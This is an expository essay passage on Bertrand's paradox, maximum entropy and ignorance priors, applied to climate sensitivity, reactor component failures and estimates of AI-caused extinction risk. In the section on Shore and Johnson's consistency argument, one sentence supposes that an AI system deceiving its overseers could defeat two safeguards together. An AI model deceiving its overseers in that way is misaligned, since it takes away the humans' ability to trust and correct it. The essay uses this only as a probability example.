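According to Shackel (2007), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, there are only two strategies for defending the principle of indifference against Bertrand's paradox. The "distinction" strategy holds that Bertrand ran several questions together and that the principle answers each of them once we separate them. The "well-posing" strategy, which Jaynes followed, holds that there is only one question, with one answer.

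The philosopher Louis Marinoff used the distinction strategy in 1994, separating seven procedures for drawing a chord. Shackel objects that Bertrand asked about random choice in general, and that we understand this question perfectly well. If we do not know which procedure somebody used, we are ignorant of one more thing, and the principle of indifference is supposed to handle ignorance. Van Fraassen had similarly objected that if someone has to tell us which quantity to treat as uniform, we no longer need the principle.

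One could also be indifferent between the procedures and average their answers, which Shackel calls meta-indifference. He objects that this requires spreading probability evenly over all the possible distributions. There are many ways to do that, so the paradox arises again for the distributions themselves. The estimates for AI extinction show the problem on a small scale. The average of 50%, 99% and 7% is 52%, but adding the 91% from the calculation by decade raises it to 62%.

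Shackel argues that Jaynes replaced Bertrand's question with a narrower one. Bertrand asked about chords of a circle, and nothing in his question requires a chord of one circle to lie on the same line as a chord of another. That requirement comes from Jaynes's example of tossing straws onto a circle. Shackel admits that he has not refuted the well-posing strategy, since someone might find another principle that selects one answer. But he sees no reason to expect this, and concludes that Bertrand's paradox still refutes the principle of indifference as a general rule.

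Shackel also gives a possible reason to reject the answer 1/4, though 1/2 and 1/3 would remain. All the diameters of a circle have the same midpoint, so spreading probability evenly over midpoints, which leads to 1/4, gives the diameters no probability at all. Shackel considers this unreasonable. Drory avoids the objection by asking only about chords that are not diameters, and 1/4 is then as good an answer as before.

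### Looking for a symmetry in extinction

Jaynes's method could still help estimate the risk of AI extinction if the problem had symmetries that anyone would accept. The most promising one concerns units. The problem doesn't specify whether to measure risk per year or per second, so the answer should not depend on that choice.

Van Fraassen applies such a requirement to the cubes. If a quantity is always positive and its unit does not matter, the only suitable distribution is the log-uniform one. For cubes with edges between 1 and 3 centimetres, it gives an edge of 2 centimetres or less a probability of $\log 2/\log 3$, or 63%. The probability that a face has an area of at most 4 square centimetres, out of a range from 1 to 9, is $\log 4/\log 9$, which is the same number. The two agree because taking a power of the length multiplies both logarithms by the same factor, which cancels. The paradox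 disappears for cubes, provided we exclude edges of length zero.

The corresponding quantity for extinction is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. This can take any positive value. If the unit of time does not matter, the distribution has to be log-uniform from zero to infinity, but it cannot be, because its total probability would be infinite. Somebody has to choose a lowest and a highest rate, and the symmetry provides neither. With a rate $\lambda$ per year, the probability of extinction within a century is $1-e^{-100\lambda}$. If the rate lies between one in a million and 1 per year, the average is

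$$\frac{1}{\ln 10^{6}}\int_{10^{-6}}^{1}\frac{1-e^{-100\lambda}}{\lambda}\,d\lambda\approx 38\%$$

Lowering the floor to one in a billion changes the answer to 25%.

A probability has no unit and cannot exceed 1, so the argument about scale does not apply to it directly. Van Fraassen, following the philosopher Peter Milne, shows that the log-uniform rule gives conflicting answers when we apply it to a proportion. Suppose a glass holds 10 cubic centimetres of wine and water, with at least 1 of each. The probability that at least half of it is water is 27% if we apply the rule to the share of water, and 50% if we apply it to the ratio of wine to water. The chances of extinction and survival in a century add up to 1, just as the shares of wine and water do. If we know that the chance of extinction is between 10% and 90%, the probability that it is at least one half is 27% when we apply the rule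 to the chance of extinction, 50% when we apply it to the odds, and 73% when we apply it to the chance of survival.

Someone who prefers the 50% could appeal to symmetry: if we know nothing about extinction or survival, exchanging the labels shouldn't change the answer. In practice we know a great deal about how the two differ, and even someone who ignored this could apply the symmetry to only one length of time. If it holds for a century, the century's survival probability is as likely to be above 50% as below. Under a constant risk, a 50% chance of surviving a century means a 93% chance of surviving each decade. So the decade's survival probability is as likely to be above 93% as below, whereas the same symmetry for decades would require it to be as likely to be above 50% as below. Jaynes rejected the answer of 1/3 for straws for a similar reason, because the even spread could hold for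 only one size of circle.

Jaynes could not solve the wine and water problem by his own method. He suggested that the problem might leave so much unspecified that no distribution could satisfy all the symmetries at once. The same seems to be true of AI extinction if we require that neither changing the length of the period nor swapping the outcomes affects the answer.

He also required anyone who states a problem to include every circumstance that common sense says might influence the result. This is easy for the straws, but for AI extinction the circumstances include how capable the systems become, whether they have destructive goals and whether people can stop them. Shifting the problem in time doesn't help either, because a century with advanced AI differs from one without it. His best evidence for the answer 1/2 was an experiment that anyone could repeat, and nobody can test the probability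 of AI extinction that way.

### Climate sensitivity

Climate scientists ran into Bertrand's paradox while estimating a number that matters a great deal. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming of the planet after the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles. In a simple model,

$$S=\frac{F}{\lambda}$$

where $S$ is the sensitivity, $F$ is the extra heat that the added carbon dioxide traps, and $\lambda$ now stands for the feedback parameter, the extra heat that the Earth sends back into space for each degree of warming. If the Earth sheds little extra heat per degree, it has to warm a lot before it is back in balance. Apart from uncertainty about $F$, each of the two quantities is therefore proportional to the reciprocal of the other.

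Suppose we knew only that the sensitivity lies between 1°C and 10°C. If we spread probability evenly over the sensitivity, the probability that it exceeds 5°C is 5/9, or 56%. If we spread it evenly over the feedback parameter, and therefore over $1/S$, which lies between 0.1 and 1, the probability is only 11%, because a sensitivity above 5°C means that $1/S$ is below 0.2, and 0.1/0.9 is 11%. Norton describes the same conflict for the colour of light, which physicists can measure by wavelength or by frequency. The wavelength intervals from 400 to 500 nanometres and from 600 to 700 nanometres are equally long, but the first covers more than twice as wide a range of frequencies.

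About 1979 the meteorologist Jule Charney made the first modern estimate of climate sensitivity without such methods. He took the results of two climate models, 2°C and 4°C, and allowed half a degree for error on either side, which gave a range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2006) recalls in *Climate sensitivity* that this range lasted for decades, while later studies often could not easily rule out values above 6°C.

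Part of the reason was the choice of prior. The physicists David Frame and Myles Allen presented a comparison at a workshop of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 2004. They used one set of observations and several priors. A uniform prior over sensitivity gave a very high upper limit for it, and a uniform prior over feedback strength gave a low one. (An upper limit here means the value that the sensitivity stays below with 95% probability.)

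In *Constraining climate forecasts*, Frame, Booth and colleagues (2005) conclude that any probability for climate sensitivity depends critically on researchers' prior assumptions as well as on observations. They proposed choosing the prior to suit the purpose of the forecast, by using a uniform distribution over the quantity being predicted. For forecasts of warming in this century, they found a sensitivity range of 1.4°C to 4.1°C, with a median of 2.4°C. For eventual warming, a uniform prior over sensitivity gave an upper limit of 11.6°C. In 2014 they corrected errors in the calculation, which raised that limit to 14.5°C, and stood by their main conclusion about the importance of priors.

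In *Comment on Frame et al.*, the climate scientist James Annan (2006) pointed out that their solution brings back the contradiction. Suppose a measurement gives some positive quantity $X$ as 2, with a standard error of 0.5. If we want to know $X$ and use a uniform prior over $X$, the probability that $X$ exceeds 3 is 2.3%. If we want to know $X^4$ and use a uniform prior over $X^4$, the probability that $X^4$ exceeds $3^4$ is 7.8%. But $X$ exceeds 3 exactly when $X^4$ exceeds $3^4$, so the two probabilities should be equal. Annan added that a uniform prior over $X$ expresses a definite belief rather than ignorance, because it makes $X$ ten times as likely to be between 10 and 20 as between 2.5 and 3.5.

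The conflict arose in the IPCC's 2007 assessment, which restated Piers Forster and Jonathan Gregory's results with a uniform prior over sensitivity. Forster and Gregory had estimated sensitivity from measurements of the heat that the Earth takes in and sends out. Nic Lewis, a critic of the high estimates, points out in *Paper justifying AR4's use of a uniform prior for estimating climate sensitivity* (2014) that their original method amounted to an almost uniform prior over the feedback parameter.

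| Prior applied to Forster and Gregory's data | Median sensitivity | Upper limit (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost uniform over the feedback parameter | 1.5–1.6°C | about 3.5°C |
| Uniform over sensitivity | 2.4°C | 14.2°C |

The observations are the same in both rows, but the upper limit is four times as high in the second. An increase of 14°C would be far more catastrophic than one of 3.5°C, so anyone who worries about the worst case would draw very different conclusions from the two rows.

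Lewis wants to replace the uniform prior with a Jeffreys prior, which depends on how strongly the data respond to the quantity being estimated. For Frame and Allen's observations, that prior gives a sensitivity of 5°C less than a hundredth of its peak weight. He grants that most climate scientists would think it ridiculous as a statement of what they believe, but defends it because its results agree with those of methods that use no prior. So a formal rule can be reasonable for a particular experiment without describing anybody's ignorance. Frame and colleagues answered that people should judge the Jeffreys prior on its own merits, apart from the errors in their own paper.

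### How more evidence narrows the gap

Annan's example also shows that more precise data can reduce the effect of the choice of prior. With the original measurement of 2 and its standard error of 0.5, the upper limit for $X$ is 2.82 under the uniform prior over $X$ and 3.11 under the uniform prior over $X^4$, a gap of 0.29. If a new measurement gave the same value with a standard error of 0.25, the limits would be 2.41 and 2.49, a gap of 0.08.

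Better evidence also makes extreme values unlikely under both priors. The chance that $X$ exceeds 3 falls from 2.3% to about 1 in 32,000 under the first prior, and from 7.8% to about 1 in 9,000 under the second. The second probability is still about 3.4 times the first. The choice of prior is now unimportant for anyone who can ignore a risk of 1 in 9,000, but it still matters to someone who multiplies a small probability by an enormous loss, as people often do with extinction.

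Climate scientists reduced their disagreement by combining independent kinds of evidence. Annan and Hargreaves (2006), in *Using multiple observationally-based constraints to estimate climate sensitivity*, used Bayes' theorem to do this and found less than a 5% chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 4.5°C. Several earlier estimates from observations had left a significant chance that it exceeds 6°C.

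A later paper by the same two scientists kept Forster and Gregory's data and changed the prior. They compared the uniform prior over sensitivity with one based on expert opinion and another that gives high values little weight. Curry (2011), in *Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity*, reports from the paper's abstract that they called the properties of the uniform prior "unacceptable" and put the upper limit on sensitivity close to 4°C under reasonable assumptions. The range narrowed partly because they let the prior express what people already knew. Lewis objects that all these priors, including the expert one, distort what the data show.

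Lewis and Grünwald (2017), in *Objectively combining AR5 instrumental period and paleoclimate climate sensitivity evidence*, instead used a formal prior with evidence from modern measurements and ancient climates. They found a range of 1.1°C to 4.05°C with a median of 1.87°C, and a method without any prior gave nearly the same result. Their median is well below Charney's average of 3°C, so the disagreement about the most likely value continued. But their upper limit was close to the one Annan and Hargreaves had found with a different method, and far below 14°C.

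Researchers cannot avoid choosing a prior, even if they do not mention one. In *Bayesian deconstruction of climate sensitivity estimates using simple models*, Annan and Hargreaves (2020) re-examined published estimates that relied on informal methods and showed that many are equivalent to a Bayesian calculation with an unstated prior.

The priors lost influence because climate scientists had measurements that bear directly on climate sensitivity. Lewis notes, for example, that very high sensitivity combined with high ocean heat uptake would have warmed the oceans more than the records show. No comparable measurements are available for the chance of human extinction from AI, and the evidence so far has done little to bring forecasters' estimates closer together. If the risk were constant at 50% a century, humanity would have a 93% chance of surviving any given decade, and if it were 7% a century,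 a 99% chance, so we should expect a decade without extinction in either case.

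## Maximum entropy: ignorance combined with partial knowledge

The rule of maximum entropy covers cases that the principle of indifference does not, in which people know a little about the outcomes but not enough to determine the probability of each. They might know, for example, that a die tends to land high, or that most experts consider extinction from AI unlikely.

### Entropy and the loaded die

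In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon was studying how much information a communication channel can carry, and he needed a measure of how uncertain a probability distribution leaves someone. The physicist Ariel Caticha (2008), in *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics*, explains that Shannon wrote down a few conditions that such a measure should meet and found that only one formula met them. For $n$ outcomes with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, it is

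$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\ln p_i$$

An outcome with probability 0 adds nothing to the sum. Shannon borrowed the name "entropy" from physicists, who already used the same expression in the theory of heat. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.69, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.33, and a coin that always lands heads has 0.

If we know only the list of outcomes, the entropy is greatest when they are all equally probable. If two outcomes have unequal probabilities $a>b$, moving a tiny amount $\delta$ from the first to the second increases the entropy by about $\delta\ln(a/b)$, so an unequal distribution can never be the maximum. Each of the $n$ outcomes therefore has probability $1/n$, and the entropy is $\ln n$. *Probabilistic Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2015) points out that this makes the principle of indifference a special case of maximum entropy.

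Jaynes, the physicist who analysed the tossed straws, turned this into a general rule in 1957. He argued that we should use the distribution with the greatest entropy among those that fit what we know, because it is "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". Any other choice, in his view, would assume something we do not know.

His best-known example is a die that somebody has thrown many times, with an average score of 4.5, where a fair die would average 3.5. What probability should each face have on the next throw? Plenty of distributions have the right average. One gives probability 1/2 to a three and 1/2 to a six, but it implies that the other four faces never come up, and nobody told us that. Its entropy is only 0.69. To find the greatest possible entropy, we use a multiplier for each of the two conditions, that the probabilities add up to 1 and that the average is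 4.5. Setting the derivative with respect to each $p_i$ to zero gives

$$-\ln p_i-1-\alpha+\beta i=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad p_i=\frac{x^{i}}{x+x^2+\dots+x^6},\qquad x=e^{\beta}$$

Each face is therefore $x$ times as probable as the next lower one. The average is 4.5 when $x$ is about 1.449, and the probabilities from one to six are 5.4%, 7.9%, 11.4%, 16.5%, 24.0% and 34.7%. The entropy is 1.61, compared with 1.79 for a fair die.

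The average alone does not imply this smooth rise. Somebody could have loaded the die to favour fives over sixes, but the rule does not account for that possibility because no evidence suggests it.

### Williamson's version

The philosopher Jon Williamson (2023), in *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*, has built a form of objective Bayesianism on this rule. Unlike Jaynes, he accepts that probabilities exist in the world independently of what anyone knows. He requires rational credences to obey the axioms of probability, to match empirical probabilities (such as long-run frequencies) as far as the evidence establishes them, and otherwise to "equivocate" between the possible outcomes as far as they can, which in practice means maximising entropy.

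Suppose an experiment has four possible outcomes, and we know only that the first has an empirical probability of 0.1. Then we should believe in the first to degree 0.1 and divide the remaining 0.9 equally among the other three, or 0.3 each.

Evidence takes priority over dividing probability equally. In *Philosophies of Probability*, Williamson (2005) quotes an example from the mathematician Jakob Bernoulli. Three ships leave port, and news comes that one has sunk. If we know only the number of ships, each is equally likely to be the lost one. But if we remember that one was rotten, badly rigged and under an inexperienced captain, we should think that ship more likely to have sunk.

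Often the evidence gives only a range for a probability. A coin might look symmetrical, which suggests a 0.5 probability of heads, but have landed heads in 47 of 100 tosses and come from a mint that reports a frequency of 0.45. Williamson would allow any credence in heads between 0.45 and 0.5, and maximum entropy then selects 0.5. With two outcomes, maximum entropy always selects the permitted value closest to one half, so if the evidence puts an event's probability between 0.7 and 0.8, the rule gives 0.7.

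### An extinction probability between 0.25% and 12%

The middle half of the AI experts' estimates in the 2022 forecasting tournament ran from 0.25% to 12%. Suppose someone accepts that the probability of human extinction from AI lies in this range and knows nothing else about it.

This person needs a list of $n$ outcomes, one of which is extinction. If extinction has probability $p$, the other outcomes share $1-p$ equally, since any unequal shares would lower the entropy. The entropy is then

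$$H(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{n-1},\qquad \frac{dH}{dp}=\ln\frac{1-p}{(n-1)\,p}$$

The derivative is positive when $p$ is below $1/n$, zero at $1/n$ and negative above it, so without any evidence the answer would be $1/n$. Given the range, the answer is still $1/n$ if the range includes it, and otherwise the end of the range closest to $1/n$.

| Outcomes on the list, one of them extinction | Answer without the range | Answer with the range |
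|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 12% |
| 5 | 20% | 12% |
| 20 | 5% | 5% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.25% |

Any list with eight entries or fewer gives 12%, and any list with 400 or more gives 0.25%. The evidence helps by excluding everything outside this range. But the ends of the range differ by a factor of 48, and only the length of the list determines where the answer falls between them.

The range itself is also open to challenge, because half of the experts gave estimates outside it. In his 2005 chapter, Williamson describes the permitted range as the smallest interval that contains all the reports. If every published estimate counts as a report, the interval covers nearly everything from 0 to 1, and the rule gives about the same answers as it would without any evidence.

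### Why the continuous version needs a base measure

The trouble comes from counting outcomes, so we might instead treat the chance of extinction as an unknown quantity $q$ between 0.25% and 12%. We would then choose a distribution over its possible values by maximum entropy and use the mean as our credence.

*Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference* (2018) notes that replacing the sum in Shannon's formula with an integral, to extend it to continuous quantities, gives an entropy that depends on which coordinate we use. For the cubes from the factory, the distribution with the greatest entropy is uniform over whichever quantity we use as the coordinate, edge or volume, so Bertrand's paradox returns.

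Jaynes's solution, published in 1968, was to compare the distribution $p$ with a second function $m$, which describes what counts as evenly spread before any evidence comes in:

$$H=-\int p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{m(x)}\,dx$$

The function $m$ is called a base measure. When we switch from edges to volumes, $p$ and $m$ change together, and the entropy stays the same. But if the evidence gives only a range, the distribution with the greatest entropy is $m$ restricted to that range and rescaled to total 1, so the rule gives back the idea of evenness we assumed in choosing $m$.

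If the chance of extinction $q$ lies between 0.25% and 12%, its mean is 6.1% under a base measure uniform over $q$, 3.0% under one uniform over the logarithm of $q$, and 1.0% under one uniform over $1/q$, which suits somebody who thinks of risks as "one in so many".

A list of outcomes also has a base measure, which is easy to miss because it counts every entry once. Choosing a partition is therefore equivalent to choosing a base measure. For example, extinction gets a probability of 1% if it is one of 100 outcomes that count equally, or if it is one of two outcomes and survival counts 99 times as much.

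Jaynes hoped to derive $m$ from the symmetries of a problem, as he had done for the straws. Williamson grants that several functions may represent a problem's symmetries, and that the choice between them can then be arbitrary. He thinks this may not matter, because if there are no grounds for preferring one set of credences to another, we can hardly fault objective Bayesianism for leaving the choice open. That is a reasonable defence of the theory's coherence, but it does not help a government that has to choose between 1% and 6%.

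Masterton, who also defends objective Bayesianism, disagrees with Williamson about how to equivocate. *Invariant Equivocation* shows that Masterton's proposal amounts to taking the centre of mass of all the probability functions that fit the evidence. The resulting probability of extinction depends on how many outcomes are listed. For two outcomes it is the midpoint of the range, 6.1%, which may seem more sensible than either end, but it falls to about 1.2% for 100 outcomes and 0.35% for 1,000.

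### The argument from consistency

Jaynes's own argument, that the rule selects the least committed distribution, convinces only people who already think they ought to be uncommitted. Later authors tried to derive the rule from requirements that anyone would accept. In 1980 John Shore and Rodney Johnson proposed that a method for choosing probabilities should give consistent results when we can solve the same problem in more than one way. Their requirements, in a modern form, are:

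- The method gives a single answer.
- Relabelling the outcomes makes no difference.
- We can treat separate groups of outcomes one at a time or all together.
- If we have separate information about two independent systems, we can treat the systems one at a time or together.
- If we have no information, the answer is the uniform distribution.

Shore and Johnson concluded that only maximum entropy satisfies all of these requirements. The last requirement, which they used without stating it, is the principle of indifference, so anyone who rejects that principle has no reason to accept their argument.

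The proof also has a gap. The philosopher of physics Jos Uffink (1997), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, argues that the proofs of uniqueness are either flawed or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions. *q-Exponential Random Graphs* (2026) describes the gap in Shore and Johnson's proof. They assumed that if we have separate pieces of information about two parts of a system, the parts must come out independent of each other, even when nothing guarantees that they are. Without this assumption, we can satisfy the requirements by maximising any member of a whole family of expressions,

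$$U_q=\Big(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)},\qquad q>0$$

and Shannon's entropy is only the case in which $q$ approaches 1. For Jaynes's die, $q=2$ gives a probability of 31.0% for a six and 2.4% for a one, where Shannon's entropy gave 34.7% and 5.4%.

The assumption about independence matters for AI. Suppose the evidence shows that each of two safeguards has a 70% chance of failing, but not whether their failures are connected. The chance that both fail could then be anything from 40% to 70%. Shannon's entropy gives 49%, the product of the two chances, which treats our ignorance of a connection as if it were evidence that none exists. Using $q=2$ gives 45%. If a single cause, such as an AI system that deceives its overseers, could defeat both safeguards, the true figure would be nearer 70%.

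Caticha (2021), in *Entropy, Information, and the Updating of Probabilities*, still defends the logarithmic form as the only suitable one, partly because independence has a privileged role in science. According to the review *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (2026), however, Shore and Johnson's original requirements allow the whole family. The choice of form makes no difference for the bounded range, where every member of the family gives 12%, 1% and 0.25% for lists of 2, 100 and 1,000 outcomes. All of them are greatest when the outcomes have equal shares, so they all depend on the list.

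The logicians Jeff Paris and Alena Vencovská gave a different derivation in 1990. They listed principles of common sense, for example that irrelevant information should not change a probability, and showed that only maximum entropy obeys them all. Paris (1998) argues in *Common sense and maximum entropy* that a single principle is enough, but notes that the result holds in a "rather narrow context". Williamson makes the more basic objection that all such derivations start by assuming we need a procedure for getting from evidence to one set of credences. Many Bayesians deny this. They agree that credences should respect known frequencies, but think that people with the same evidence may reasonably differ.

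### The argument from the worst case

Williamson's own argument concerns the losses that beliefs can lead to. Suppose that when an outcome occurs, a person who gave it probability $p$ loses $-\ln p$. Someone who was certain of the outcome loses nothing, and the loss grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0. Williamson derives this logarithmic form from a few conditions, including that the loss should depend only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred, and that losses from independent questions should add up.

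With $n$ outcomes and no evidence, a person who gives each outcome a probability of $1/n$ loses $\ln n$ whatever happens. Any other distribution gives some outcome less than $1/n$, and the loss is greater than $\ln n$ if that outcome occurs, so the uniform distribution has the smallest worst-case loss. Williamson, generalising a 1979 theorem by the mathematician Flemming Topsøe, extends this result to partial knowledge. If the evidence confines the empirical probabilities to a suitable set, the credences with the smallest worst-case expected loss are those with the greatest entropy in the set.

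For the extinction range, this protection increases the expected loss if the true chance is near the low end. With two outcomes, the theorem gives a credence of 12%. If the true chance is 12%, this credence has an expected loss of 0.37, compared with 0.45 for a credence of 3%. If the true chance is 0.25%, the expected loss is 0.13 for the 12% credence and 0.04 for the 3% credence. Someone who considers the low end more plausible has no reason to accept this trade, and the argument does not show that they are wrong.

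The problem with the list also affects this argument. With 100 outcomes, the person is trying to predict which of the 100 will happen, so each of the 99 futures without extinction matters as much as extinction does. Giving extinction 12% would raise the loss in each of those 99 cases from 4.61 to 4.72. The recommended credence falls from 12% to 1% to avoid this small extra loss, even though someone interested only in extinction would not need to tell those futures apart.

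Williamson (2005) considered caution the most decisive reason for the rule. His example is a patient whose symptoms fit both meningitis and flu, with no evidence about which is more common. A doctor who spreads credence evenly will not dismiss meningitis, as a doctor who gives it probability zero would. This is a good reason to avoid extreme credences without evidence. But if AI extinction is one of 1,000 listed outcomes, the rule gives it the lowest probability that the evidence permits, which few people would call cautious.

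Landes and Williamson (2013), in *Objective Bayesianism and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, found that minimising the worst-case loss can lead to generalised forms of entropy other than Shannon's. They suggest that Shannon's form follows if we also require language invariance, which means that the same premises should lead to the same conclusions in every language that can express them. This requirement covers fewer changes of language than it seems to. Under maximum entropy, adding words about the weather to our vocabulary doesn't change the probability of extinction, and it shouldn't, but replacing "humanity survives" with 99 separate descriptions of survival does change it.

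### Conflicts with ordinary updating

Once we are told that the die under the cup shows an even number, maximum entropy gives a six a probability of 1/3, just as updating did. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld showed in 1986 that the two methods agree when the evidence only excludes some outcomes. He also showed that they need not agree on other kinds of evidence, such as an average, and that the results of maximum entropy depend on how finely we divide the possibilities, even when every division fits the same evidence.

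Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony had found the conflict in 1971. It is easiest to see with a three-sided die. If we know the average score, maximum entropy gives the faces probabilities in the proportions $1:x:x^2$, so the probability of a two is

$$p_2=\frac{x}{1+x+x^2}$$

This is 1/3 when $x=1$, which corresponds to an average of 2, and less than 1/3 for every other average. Suppose someone knows nothing about the die, and therefore gives a two probability 1/3, but expects to learn its average soon. The axioms of probability require their present credence to be a weighted mean of the credences they might have after learning the average. None of those can exceed 1/3, so their mean is 1/3 only if the person is already certain that the average is 2, which contradicts the claim to know nothing about the die. If they instead thought the average equally likely to be 1.5 or 2.5, their present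 credence in a two would have to be 26.8%.

Defenders can reply that "the average is 2.5" is not one of the die's outcomes, so a person need not have any credence in it beforehand. Williamson accepts the conflict and argues that we should give up updating by conditional probability where it disagrees with maximum entropy. Caticha treats the two methods as special cases of a more general one. These replies keep the theory coherent. But people do form expectations about what the evidence about a risk will show, and a rule that cannot include them leaves out something forecasters normally use.

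Uffink raised another problem in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, about the first step of the die example. Jaynes knew only the average of some past throws, and he required the probabilities to have the same average. Uffink finds Jaynes's justification for this step unsatisfactory and considers several alternatives. The problem is obvious with a small sample. If someone has thrown the die once and got a six, the observed average is 6, and the only distribution with that average makes a six certain on every throw.

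Williamson avoids this by using a confidence interval, a range of values that the sample makes credible. But he uses the narrowest interval within which a person is "prepared to infer" that the probability lies, and people can differ on this. Events that have never happened pose a further difficulty, because their observed frequency is zero.

### Whether a language carries evidence

Williamson does not deny that maximum entropy depends on how we describe the possibilities. He discusses a book that may or may not be colourful. In a language whose only relevant word is "colourful", maximum entropy gives a probability of 1/2 that the book is not colourful. A second language instead has the words "red", "blue" and "green", and a book may be any combination of the three. Only one of the eight possible descriptions involves no colour, so the probability is 1/8.

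Paris and Vencovská replied that a person who moves from the first language to the second should keep the old word and add the fact that "colourful" means "red, blue or green". Williamson reports that the probability then stays at 1/2, but the calculation does not support this. Eight combinations of the four words are consistent with the definition, and maximum entropy gives each of them 1/8. The book is colourless in only one, so the probability that it is colourless is 1/8. The person can keep the 1/2 only by adding it as a further constraint, and the result then depends on which language the person learned first.

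Williamson does not rely on that reply, since he agrees that two people with different languages will still disagree. He argues that they should. Languages evolve to help people describe the world and reason about it efficiently, so a language contains implicit evidence. If a language has dozens of words for snow, for example, we can infer something about where its speakers live. Since credences ought to depend on evidence, they ought to depend on language too.

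Williamson supports this with an example from the philosopher Colin Howson. Suppose there are two individuals, and we want the probability that at least one has a certain property. A language with no names for the individuals distinguishes three cases (neither has it, one does, both do), so the probability is 2/3. A language that can name them distinguishes eight cases, and the probability is 3/4. He points out that the first language suits bosons, particles that physicists cannot tell apart, and the second suits ordinary objects. The choice of language does reflect knowledge here, but physicists learned from experiments which particles to count in which way.

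The vocabulary for AI futures has no such history. Speakers would have noticed if their words for snow were useless, but nobody has lived through the outcomes that "AI extinction" or "technical plateau" describe. People also use the same English words to build different lists of possibilities. On Williamson's approach, the basic possibilities are all the combinations of a language's simplest statements being true or false. If "AI kills everyone" is one of the simplest statements, it is true in half of the combinations, and the evidence from the tournament brings the answer down to 12%. If we define it as four simpler statements that must all be true, it is true in one combination out of 16, and the answer is 6.25%. With nine statements, it is true in one out of 512, and the answer is 0.25%. English does not determine which of these definitions is right. Williamson himself writes that work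 remains to make the knowledge in a language explicit and quantitative.

Any rule that selects a single probability will face some version of this problem. Joseph Halpern and Daphne Koller proved in 1995 that a rule that respects the evidence and ignores irrelevant information can be independent of language only if it keeps every probability function that fits the evidence. For AI extinction, that would mean reporting the whole range from 0.25% to 12%.

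## Priors for events that have never happened

The calculations so far have not accounted for the fact that AI has not yet caused human extinction. Statisticians combine such a record with an ignorance prior using a method that goes back to Laplace. Engineers use it for components that have never failed, and forecasters have used it for disasters and inventions that have never happened.

### The rule of succession

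Suppose an event has the same unknown probability $p$ of happening in every year, and the years are otherwise unconnected. If we know nothing about $p$, we might start with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. For any particular $p$, the chance of $n$ years without the event is $(1-p)^n$. Bayes' theorem tells us to weight each value of $p$ by that chance and rescale the weights so that they total 1, which gives the density $(n+1)(1-p)^n$. The probability of the event next year is the average of $p$ under this density:

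$$\int_0^1 p\,(n+1)(1-p)^n\,dp=\frac{1}{n+2}$$

If the event has happened $S$ times in $n$ years, the same calculation gives $(S+1)/(n+2)$, which is Laplace's rule of succession. Laplace applied it to the sunrise. Someone who had seen the sun rise $n$ times, and knew nothing else about it, would give the next sunrise a probability of $(n+1)/(n+2)$. This is the frequency they would have observed if they had watched two extra days, one with a sunrise and one without. For an event that has never happened, the one extra occurrence keeps the probability above zero.

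As Bertrand's paradox showed, a uniform prior over $p$ conflicts with a uniform prior over its square root. In 1946 the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior that avoids this conflict, the same prior Lewis wanted to use for climate sensitivity. It weights each value by the square root of the Fisher information $I$, which measures how well the data can distinguish that value from its neighbours. For a single yes-or-no trial, $I(p)=1/(p(1-p))$. This is greatest near 0 and 1, where a given number of trials gives the most precise estimate of $p$.

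If we express the same probability on another scale $\varphi$, the information becomes $I(p)\,(dp/d\varphi)^2$. Its square root therefore changes by exactly the factor that makes up for the stretching or shrinking of the scale:

$$\sqrt{I(\varphi)}\,d\varphi=\sqrt{I(p)}\,dp$$

Jeffreys' rule gives the same prior for an event's probability $p$ whichever parameter we apply it to. For example, values of $p$ below 1/4 get a probability of 1/3 whether we apply the rule to $p$, its square root or the odds. After $n$ trials without the event, the probability of the event on the next trial is $1/(2n+2)$, which for large $n$ is about half of Laplace's $1/(n+2)$. The prior works as if we had already seen half an event and half a non-event before the first trial.

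The probability implied by the Jeffreys prior depends on what counts as a trial. If each year is one trial, the prior implies an 82% chance that the event happens within the first ten years, but if each decade is one trial, it implies 50%.

### Components that have never failed

Engineers who assess nuclear power plants routinely face this problem, because a valve or pump may have worked every time it was needed. The *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Atwood, LaChance and colleagues, 2003), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explains how to estimate failure probabilities from such records. Analysts who want a prior that adds as little as possible to the data can use the Jeffreys prior. Under this prior, a pump that has started on all 99 attempts has a 1 in 200 chance of failing on the next one. For failures over time, the estimated rate is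 half a failure divided by the hours of operation.

Laplace's rule would put the pump's chance of failure at 1 in 101, so the choice of prior changes the estimate by a factor of two even after 99 trials. With fewer trials, the ignorance prior can be badly wrong. *Application of the Bayes equation to predicting reactor system reliability* points out that having no prior information amounts to assuming a 50% failure probability, "hardly an appropriate estimate" for a reactor's emergency shutdown system.

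Engineers can often do better than an ignorance prior. One method sets the prior's mean at the failure rate of similar components and uses maximum entropy to keep the prior otherwise as vague as possible. Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt (2021), in *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events*, calculated such rates from the records of US plants, mostly for 2006 to 2020, for use in the Commission's risk models. Even an ignorance prior does little harm in this field, because an engineer assessing a pump has other pumps as a reference class and can keep testing the pump itself. Human extinction caused by AI has no such reference class and cannot be tested.

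### Where to start counting

To apply Laplace's rule to a longer period, we multiply the chances of getting through each year. After $n$ years without the event, the chance of getting through the next one is $(n+1)/(n+2)$, then $(n+2)/(n+3)$, and so on. Almost everything cancels, and the probability that the event happens within the next $m$ years is

$$1-\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}=\frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

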